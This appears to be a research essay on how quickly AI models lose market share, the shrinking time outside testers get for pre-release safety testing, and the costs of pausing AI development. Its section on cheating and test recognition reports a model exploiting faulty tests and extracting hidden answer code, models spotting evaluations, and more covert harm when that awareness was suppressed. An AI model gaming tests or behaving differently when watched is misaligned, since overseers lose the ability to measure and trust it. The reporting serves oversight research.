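The researchers measure capability in standard deviations, based on the spread among models on sale. They estimate θ at 2.74, meaning that a version one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one gets about 15 times its share. Frontier capability grows by 1.03 standard deviations a year (g), and the average frontier version has a share of 1.6%. The formula then gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year. A method that counts who gained share, and uses neither θ nor g, gives 2.56.

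The same formula applies to a whole developer. A developer with 27% of the market that released nothing new while its rivals kept up their pace of releases would lose 2.07 log points a year, which means losing 15% of its share in four weeks and 38% in twelve. The loss would be much slower if every developer stopped releasing models at the same time.

The formula also explains fairly well why models lose share faster in some uses than others. A frontier version loses half of its share in nine weeks in programming, where buyers care most about capability, and in about seven months in role-play. Across twelve uses, the measured declines were on average close to the predicted ones.

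Data on individual releases support the formula less well. In the eight weeks after a rival release, established versions lost no more share to a strong newcomer than to a weaker one. Releases overlap so much that they could hide a difference, but the evidence for the formula comes from comparing products and uses, not from tracking the effect of each release.

The formula does not include the price of chips or their useful life. If chips lasted twice as long, a model awaiting release would lose its market just as quickly, unless the change also affected how fast rivals improved. Better chips can speed up this loss by helping rivals train stronger models, but that effect is separate from an owner's effort to earn back the cost of old chips.

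### Models and chips compared

The researchers estimate that a model version depreciates by 3.2 log points a year. Company accounts give servers useful lives of five to six years, which the researchers convert to between 0.28 and 0.33 log points a year. A model version therefore loses value about ten times as fast as the servers that run it.

Resale prices support the same conclusion. The price of the 40-gigabyte A100 fell 84% over nearly six years, or about 0.32 log points a year.

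This comparison is not quite fair, because the chip's decline is measured in dollars and the model's as a share of a growing market. If the whole market grew as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a version's revenue in dollars would fall by 67–78% in its first year, roughly three and a half to five times as fast as the A100's price fell.

A version must also earn its value quickly. If a version is worth $1 billion and its value falls at 3.2 log points a year, it initially loses value at a rate of $3.2 billion a year. A 10% return for investors adds $0.1 billion a year. Revenue after running costs must therefore start at $3.3 billion a year, or $1 billion about every four months.

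A leading model may have little time to pay for itself. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, from August to December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken its base model within three. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion in those four months after paying for the computing power to serve customers. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. These figures don't show that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because the $2 billion covers all of OpenAI's products and much of the research will help later models.

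What a developer learns from building a model lasts much longer than the model's sales. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that improved the developer's position relative to the leading developers. They estimate that this gain shrinks by 0.5–0.7 log points a year, so half of it is left after 12 to 17 months. The estimate is imprecise, but it fits the sales record on OpenRouter, where Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks, although its individual versions came and went. Delaying one version puts some of its sales at risk, but the developer keeps the data, methods and skills behind it.

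### What a late release costs

The weekly decline gives a rough estimate of the share lost to a delay, assuming a late version starts with the share it would have had on that date if it had come out on time. A version released four weeks late then starts with 24% less share, because e^(−0.07 × 4) is 0.76. One released twelve weeks late starts with 57% less.

These percentages overstate the loss of revenue. Some of the decline comes from the developer's own next version, whose sales the developer keeps. With the 14% estimate, removing that part lowers the decline to 0.06 log points a week. The market also grows during the wait. OpenAI's revenue has grown by about 1.1 log points a year and Anthropic's by about 1.5, so the table uses 1.3, or 0.025 a week. The table shows a late version's weekly revenue at launch, using an invented figure of $100 million a week for an on-time launch.

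| Weekly revenue at launch | Four weeks late | Twelve weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share only | $76 million | $43 million |
| Leaving out the part lost to the developer's own next version | $79 million | $49 million |
| Also allowing for market growth | $87 million | $66 million |

The late version would be earning this reduced amount by then anyway, so under this assumption the developer loses only the sales it missed while waiting. Those sales total about $370 million for a four-week delay and $980 million for a twelve-week delay.

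The developer also keeps selling its older models during the wait. If half of the new version's sales would have come from customers of those models, the loss falls to about $190 million for a four-week delay and $490 million for a twelve-week delay. The proportion could be much higher. Claude 4 Sonnet came out at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Demirer and colleagues found that the older version lost about as much usage as the new one gained. Delaying Claude 4 Sonnet by two or three weeks would therefore probably have cost Anthropic little revenue on OpenRouter. A twelve-week delay would have given rivals more time to win over customers of the older version.

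The assumed starting share for a late version may be too high. Buyers take five and a half weeks to complete about half of their response to a new release, so a late version needs time to build the share that an on-time one would already have. It may also miss the most loyal customers. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues from OpenRouter data that the first users to find a model that solves their problem tend to stay with it, while later arrivals are often only experimenting. However, a developer can use the delay to improve the model, which would raise its starting share.

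A developer can sometimes do better by saving up small improvements for one larger release. This happens in Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model, which assumes that each release has a fixed cost, including evaluation and safety work. In their simulation of two competing developers, each releases four times a year when a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, and about one and a half times a year when it costs 4%.

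The simulation also suggests that society would gain from more frequent releases than competition produces. But it counts only developers' profits and buyers' benefits, not harm from unsafe models, so it can't show whether faster release is better overall.

Some evidence suggests that developers time their releases in response to each other. Anthropic's eight frontier versions in the main sample came out a median of one week after a rival's. Rivals released a frontier version about every five weeks, so random timing would usually have produced a gap of about three or four weeks. Anthropic may have hurried to respond, but holding finished models back until a rival released one would produce the same pattern. Eight releases are also too few to rule out chance.

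### Buyers who can easily leave

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models. Programming accounts for about half of the usage that the site classifies by purpose. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch models more slowly. In consumer products, an old version may lose its users even faster because the developer usually makes the new one the default, but those users stay with the developer.

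How fast a model loses its market depends on the type of customer. For translation, the formula predicts a decline of 0.032 log points a week, but the researchers found none, partly because translation customers kept adopting a new version for most of its first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers also chose the least capable models of any group they studied, so developers have little reason to rush out a more capable model for them.

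A version's revenue in dollars may hold up even when its market share falls quickly. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after that year was earning only 8% less than soon after launch. With a stricter definition of a frontier version, the fall is 39%. Both figures exclude versions withdrawn earlier. OpenRouter's revenue has also grown faster than that of the largest developers, so the 67–78% fall is a better guide for those developers.

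### How quickly businesses switch

Surveys suggest that most businesses rarely drop a model provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of enterprise teams switched providers in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Companies mostly add new providers without dropping old ones, so a developer can lose share of spending while keeping nearly all of its customers.

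The shares depend on the survey. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* puts OpenAI at about 56% of spending but also finds Anthropic and Google gaining. Okta, which sells login software, reports that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026.

A company with a second supplier may still use it very little. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud, with data up to mid-2025. Most of those that used several models gave more than 90% of their work to one. They could still switch quickly, since the share using the older leading models dropped as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But OpenAI kept many of these customers because GPT-4o was its own model.

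Changing models takes work. At a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, described in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), staff have to check the quality of the new model's output, its speed in each region and its cost. They also have to rewrite their prompts, the instructions given to the model, because prompts tuned for one model can make another look worse than it is.

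Many projects don't replace a retired model until it stops working. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes in public GitHub projects that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the developer had shut it down. Among projects that named their new model, only 8% switched to a different provider. The study overstates how slowly customers move, because it mostly leaves out projects that had switched before the developer announced the retirement.

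Customers do not always leave for a much cheaper model either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from mid-2025, when closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. However, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

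Coding tools are the customers a developer is most likely to lose by releasing a model late. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications on OpenRouter and found that a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week. In coding applications, this usually happened the week the version came out. These applications also replaced old versions faster than most others.

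The decline is probably slower than 0.07 log points a week for business customers as a whole. Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses, kept growing through its weak third quarter of 2026, so most of its customers evidently did not leave within weeks.

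## Whether testing time has shrunk, and why

Developers in a hurry to sell a model could save time by cutting pre-release testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had done so. Eight people familiar with the matter said the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a reasoning model released that month, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

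GPT-4's six months of testing set an unusually high standard, though that figure covers the whole exercise and individual experts may have had much less time. OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to try to break the model, and one of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). Some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test lasting a few days might have missed them.

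In July 2026, outside testers told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test models. They were describing the industry as a whole and did not give their names or say which models they meant, so their accounts are hard to compare with published dates.

### The published record

Most of the table comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

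METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
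| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not named | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | One week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
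| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not published |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | AISI | Not published |

Nearly all of these periods are shorter than the EU recommends. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. GPT-5 came closest. METR received access on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, though its testing took only three of those four weeks.

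The table does not show a steady decline in testing time, however. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be a low-risk, incremental improvement. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days, but CAISI had a week with both of the last two models.

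The o3 row also complicates the *Financial Times* report. OpenAI says METR spent 15 days testing o3 and o4-mini, which is short but more than a few days. Other testers, including OpenAI's staff, may have had less time.

Earlier releases give better evidence that testing time has shrunk. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, and Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro that February. If these periods were typical, most of the fall happened before 2025. But they cover whole testing programmes, which people joined and left along the way, while the table mostly shows how long one organisation had.

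### Gaps in the record

Some published testing periods count days of access, and others count days of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release but had less time than that to test it. Apollo said the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

There are also few testing times to compare after April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, includes AISI's findings but not how long AISI had for testing. It does report how long two contractors spent trying to get past the model's safeguards. One spent about 100 hours and completed one of its assigned harmful tasks, and the other spent about 16 hours and completed none.

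METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of a new model between November 2025 and June 2026. METR ran a wider risk assessment in February and March, so the gap may reflect a change in its work rather than a loss of access.

Developers rarely publish how long their own tests take. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, so it may already know a lot about the model when outside testers first see it. It also tests some models less because it considers them less dangerous. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because the model was no more capable than the company's best existing models. It did not use expert testers or run trials of how much the model helps people.

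The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than testers made to Axios. Outside testers often get a week or two, which is less than the EU recommends and probably less than they got in 2023 and early 2024. It is unclear whether the time has kept shrinking since then.

### What testers can do in a week

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems. They can try simple ways of getting around the safeguards and run existing tests, but they seldom have time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model work through a long task, or repeat a test that went wrong.

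Developers have practical reasons to keep the testing period short. A long one can delay the release and takes up the time of staff who supervise the testers. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version the public gets.

A week of testing also covers less than it used to, because newer models can do longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that varied how much computing power, measured in tokens, a model could use on each task. About 8% of the tasks in the main set of hacking tests were solved only when the model could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

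The limit on tokens greatly affects how capable a model looks. AISI estimated the longest hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit increasingly underestimates what a new model can do.

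By July 2026, AISI was allowing Claude Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack. The model completed the attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, and AISI thought a higher limit would probably have improved its results.

Large tests like this are slow when a developer restricts how fast testers can use the model. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its limits. At a hypothetical limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, ten attempts at 2.5 million tokens each would take a little over four hours. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would take almost seven days, so a tester with a week of access could run little else.

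Better access to models could make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers see the probability a model gives each possible next token, so they would need fewer attempts to get reliable results.

Automation has helped too. Anthropic's automated audit ran about 3,200 simulated investigations on Claude Opus 5, far more than people could do by hand in a few weeks. But such an audit covers only the situations its designers thought of, and people still need to check surprising results.

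### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Cheating can leave testers without a usable result. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

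| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. With more time, testers could repair the faulty tasks and run them again.

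More testing time helps less if a model behaves well because it knows that someone is testing it. AISI showed Claude Opus 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked which was real. The model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. It seldom mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but it might have suspected this without saying so. AISI therefore could not be confident that the model would behave as well in real use as in tests.

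*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the models did more covert harm. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which has an interest in deeper access to models, but AISI's results are consistent with these findings.

AISI and Anthropic have worked on making tests more realistic. This takes research that no one can do in the week before a release, so a longer testing period would solve only part of the problem.

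### When developers have waited

Some developers have accepted delays for safety or security. Anthropic postponed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay came before training, so it added no time for testing the finished model. If Anthropic had kept to a planned release date, the delay might even have shortened testing.

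A shortage of chips could also delay a training run, and Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. But in its prospectus, Anthropic attributes this delay to security. The shortage may have lowered the financial cost of waiting, because Anthropic could have used the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's hacking ability is an obvious reason for caution. As of July 2026 it was the only model to have completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. However, restricting access also reduces the number of chips needed to run the model, because fewer customers use it.

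Anthropic's later choices fit the security explanation better. By July it was selling the highly capable Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that block harmful requests, but it kept Claude Mythos 5 off its public chat service. A company mainly trying to save chips would have had reason to restrict both. But Anthropic may have had more computing power in July than in April, so a shortage could have played a part in the first decision.

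OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in internal safety tests. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned release. A chip shortage would not explain the test results, though it could have made the decision to cancel easier. There is no well-documented case of Google delaying a model for safety.

These cases show that companies can wait when they find a specific problem. They are weaker evidence about whether companies will allow extra weeks for testers who have not found one yet.

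### Competition with rivals

Competition is the cause of short testing with the most direct support. People who spoke to the *Financial Times* said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, EconoTimes reports. Developers also have reason to worry because a typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in 12 weeks.

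If competition is the main cause of shorter testing, testing should be shortest just after a rival releases a strong model. Researchers could check this by comparing how long a developer tests models released in the weeks after a rival's with how long it tests those released at quieter times. They would need data on many more testing periods than developers have published, and would have to account for how much each model differed from the one before.

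The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, which is hard to explain by competition, since rivals were releasing models often. Criticism of the short tests, or a closer working relationship between the two organisations, may have outweighed the pressure to release quickly.

### Access that developers can refuse

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short testing periods and limited access result largely from a voluntary system. Testers who want to see the next model have to stay on good terms with its developer.

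Outside evaluators depend heavily on the developer's goodwill, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI gave METR its access, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the results. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

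Developers can offer testers only three days because access is voluntary. That does not explain why a developer would want to, but it probably makes the other pressures more effective, since testers cannot insist on more time.

If testing periods are short partly because access is voluntary, a binding minimum should lengthen them for the models it covers but not for others. The EU's code has not obviously had this effect so far. Seven months after it came out, AISI got three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

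METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety policies published by AI companies. Nine set out when or how often the company will test its models, and nine give conditions for halting a release. A company can follow its testing schedule and still give outside testers only a few days.

### Computing power for tests

The computing that outside testers need costs little by a developer's standards, although a developer short of chips might still limit how much they can use a model. AISI's ten attempts at the company network attack could have used up to a billion tokens. Even at ten times the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, that many tokens would cost about $19,000, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's computing bill.

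The cost is a bigger problem for small testing organisations that pay for their own testing, and computing is only part of it. One tester told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Developers' internal safety research uses more computing power, so a shortage could affect it more. If chips are the main constraint, limits on testers should loosen when chips are plentiful, and developers should start running larger tests of their own. If the limits stay in place during a glut, security concerns, a lack of staff time or neglect are more likely explanations.

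### Stock listings

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, nine months after releasing the last of its models with a published testing period. Pressure from public shareholders therefore cannot explain the one-week tests of early 2025, although the company may have started trying to impress future investors well before then.

A stock market listing could shorten testing in future by making a missed revenue target more damaging. Evidence of this would be releases that cluster just before the end of a quarter and get less testing than those at other times. Comparing Anthropic's record before and after November 2026 would be useful, especially alongside that of a developer that stayed private.

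In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks who inside the company could insist on a delay. Anthropic's filing says that safety assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. Its policy normally leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy. Sharma proposes that, before any launch, a company should estimate how a 90-day delay would affect its computing bills, cash, financial targets and staff pay. If companies published the results, outsiders could see whether fixed payments make a long delay hard to afford.

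### Chip costs

The news reports, testers' accounts and studies above attribute shorter testing to competition, voluntary access and the cost of running tests. None links it to chip depreciation. Depreciation could contribute indirectly, for example by raising the fixed payments of a developer short of cash, but this is an inference from how the industry works.

H100 rents fell by about a quarter between mid-2024 and early 2025, and were lower still that autumn. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew over the same period. If falling chip values led developers to cut testing, that time should have shrunk. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because there are so few models to compare.

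Some testing was already short before Anthropic made most of its purchase commitments. METR had only about a week for most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the commitments grew nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026. The commitments might have shortened testing further, but this is hard to check because Anthropic did not publish how long AISI tested Claude Opus 5.

Comparing companies that own their chips with those that rent them could separate the effect of fixed payments from that of competition, which affects both groups. If fixed payments are the main reason for short testing, Google, which owns its chips, should give testers more time than OpenAI or Anthropic does. The "number of weeks" Google allowed for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 seems long by later standards, but OpenAI, which rented its chips, gave outside testers about ten weeks with GPT-4o that spring. A fair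 comparison would need all three companies to publish how long the same tester, such as AISI, had with each of their models in the same year.

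## What a pause would do to chips, debts and developers

Even if chip depreciation has not shortened testing, it could make a pause in AI development expensive. The cost would depend on what the pause forbids. A government, or companies acting together, could stop new releases, the training of frontier models, the building of data centres or the manufacture of chips, and some of these restrictions would make existing chips more valuable.

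### A pause on releases

Nearly all chips would stay in use. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 rented chips would still owe $180 million a month, but it could keep selling its older models and continue its research. It would lose only the extra income from its unreleased model. If its rivals had to wait too, none could overtake its older models in the meantime. A pause would most hurt developers that badly need a stronger model to bring in cash.

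Anthropic has already imposed this kind of pause on itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The pause delayed some launches.

Developers can still train stronger models during a release pause and use them internally, including for AI research. After a long pause, the public could see a large jump in capability.

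### A pause on frontier training

A training pause would free many of the 70,000 chips that the same developer uses for research, at a cost of $126 million a month. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer would still owe that money. It could use the freed chips to serve more customers or run safety tests and small experiments, but that work might not occupy all of them.

A developer with flexible contracts could pass the loss to the chips' owner. Anthropic can cancel its agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and SpaceX would then have to find new customers while other developers were also giving up chips. Rents would probably fall, though perhaps not far, because most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Neoclouds with short loans would be in trouble first, since an H100 that rents for $1.70 an hour doesn't earn enough to repay a typical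 three-year loan. Google could move some chips to advertising and its other businesses.

Chip depreciation would do the most damage in this kind of pause. Nvidia could still release better chips every year, so older ones would keep becoming obsolete while demand for them shrank.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that covers existing chips. Member countries would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory. The chips could still run existing models, but nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

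That limit is very low by frontier standards. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would need about 700,000 hours to do 10²⁴ operations, or about $1.6 million at $2.35 an hour. Frontier developers would have to find other work for nearly all the chips they use for large training runs. The large cloud companies would have few chips to move, because most of theirs are already in big data centres that inspectors could monitor.

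### A pause on building data centres

If construction stopped, existing chips could still do any kind of work, including frontier training. They would become scarcer relative to demand, so their owners could charge more. A developer with a long contract at a fixed price would gain from this, while one that needed more capacity would lose. Anthropic would be in both positions. It has large contracts running, but at the end of June 2026 it also had $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. It might not owe rent on sites that never opened, but it would lose the computing power it expected from them.

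Companies with half-finished buildings would do worst. They would owe interest on their construction loans with no rent coming in, and might have chips with nowhere to install them. Keeping an H100 in storage for a year would lose its owner about $12,000 of income after running costs, at $2.35 an hour, while newer chips came out. Owners of finished data centres might retire old chips sooner, because replacing them would be the only way to get more computing power from the same building.

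Some local governments have tried short pauses. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for new data centres for a year. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. President Trump, by contrast, backed building more data centres in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A local moratorium does little to slow AI development if the developer can build somewhere else.

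### A pause on making chips

Stopping chip production would protect the value of existing chips, because few of them would break and they lose most of their value when better chips appear.

The effect could be large. If the rent stays the same, a $40,000 H100 rented out 70% of the time at $2.35 an hour earns about $72,000 over six years, after running costs. If the rent falls by 20% a year, it earns about $38,000 and never quite pays for itself.

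A halt to chip production would hurt Nvidia and its suppliers most, since they would have expensive factories and staff with nothing to make. Developers would keep their current rents until their contracts ran out, then probably pay more. A ban only on better chip designs would hurt manufacturers less. Existing chips would also become obsolete more slowly, but their supply would keep growing, which could push rents down.

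### Pausing alone and pausing together

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer with 27% of the market would lose share at 2.07 log points a year if it alone stopped improving its models. If every proprietary developer (one that keeps its weights private) stopped, each would lose share at 0.53 log points a year. If these rates held for a full year, the developer would lose 87% of its share by stopping alone (1 − e^(−2.07)) and 41% if all proprietary developers stopped together (1 − e^(−0.53)).

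Proprietary developers would still lose market share in a joint pause because customers could move to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The lower rate uses the same formula as the higher one, but assumes that only open-weight models, which hold 19% of the market, keep improving. This gives 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03, or roughly 0.53.

The 41% is too low if open-weight models keep improving that fast, because their market share would grow during the pause and speed up the proprietary developers' losses. The last column of the table applies the formula under that assumption.

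| Length of pause | Share lost alone | Share lost together, at the starting rate | Share lost together, as open-weight models gain ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| Six months | 64% | 23% | 37% |
| One year | 87% | 41% | 75% |

The same correction raises the loss from pausing alone for a year only slightly, to 92%. So the advantage of pausing together is large for a pause of a few months but smaller for a pause of a year, unless open-weight developers pause too. In practice, those developers might slow down anyway if they had no stronger proprietary models to learn from.

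Most business customers would leave more slowly than these OpenRouter figures imply. The figures also measure market share, not revenue. If the market kept growing at 1.3 log points a year, about the pace of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a developer that paused alone for a year would lose about 54% of its revenue.

A joint pause could save developers a lot of money because they would not need to spend it keeping up with each other. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of what developers spend on new model versions in a year replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. In the study's simulation, developers acting as a cartel released models less often than competing developers did.

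That result also explains why developers can't simply agree to slow down. Competition authorities might treat such an agreement as a way to restrict supply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### If revenue stopped growing

In a joint pause, today's models would stay competitive for longer, but developers have signed contracts that assume rapid growth. Anthropic, for example, has to pay $69.8 billion for computing in the year from October 2026, and its other operating costs are about $30 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, it would be about $32 billion short that year. It has reserves of about $228 billion.

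From October 2027, Anthropic's computing payments rise to about $116 billion a year, and its yearly shortfall would grow to about $79 billion. Its reserves would run out in the first half of 2030. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic could cancel some commitments, and new customers might still adopt its existing models. But it suggests Anthropic could survive a pause of a year or two without any growth.

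OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects revenue to rise from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to use up $40 billion of cash that year. If revenue stayed at $35 billion and it could not cut spending, it would use up $110 billion. It would then have to renegotiate its contracts or find a rescuer, perhaps a supplier such as Oracle that depends on its payments.

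Shareholders could lose heavily even if both companies survived. A share price based on several more years of growth would fall long before the company missed a payment.

### Anthropic drops one pledge and proposes another

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause even if other developers did not. It would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The policy was voluntary, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a new version without that commitment.

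The company gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

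In June, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called instead for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, Quartz (2026) reports. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Anthropic accepted that a single company could pause more easily alone, but said this would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

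Critics faulted the proposal on different grounds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with the warning but argues that Anthropic understated how hard the technology would be to control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* points out that Anthropic was calling to slow a race in which it was a front-runner. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

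### The September call for a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that spending even an extra year or two on alignment (making models behave as intended) could now greatly reduce the risk.

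Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

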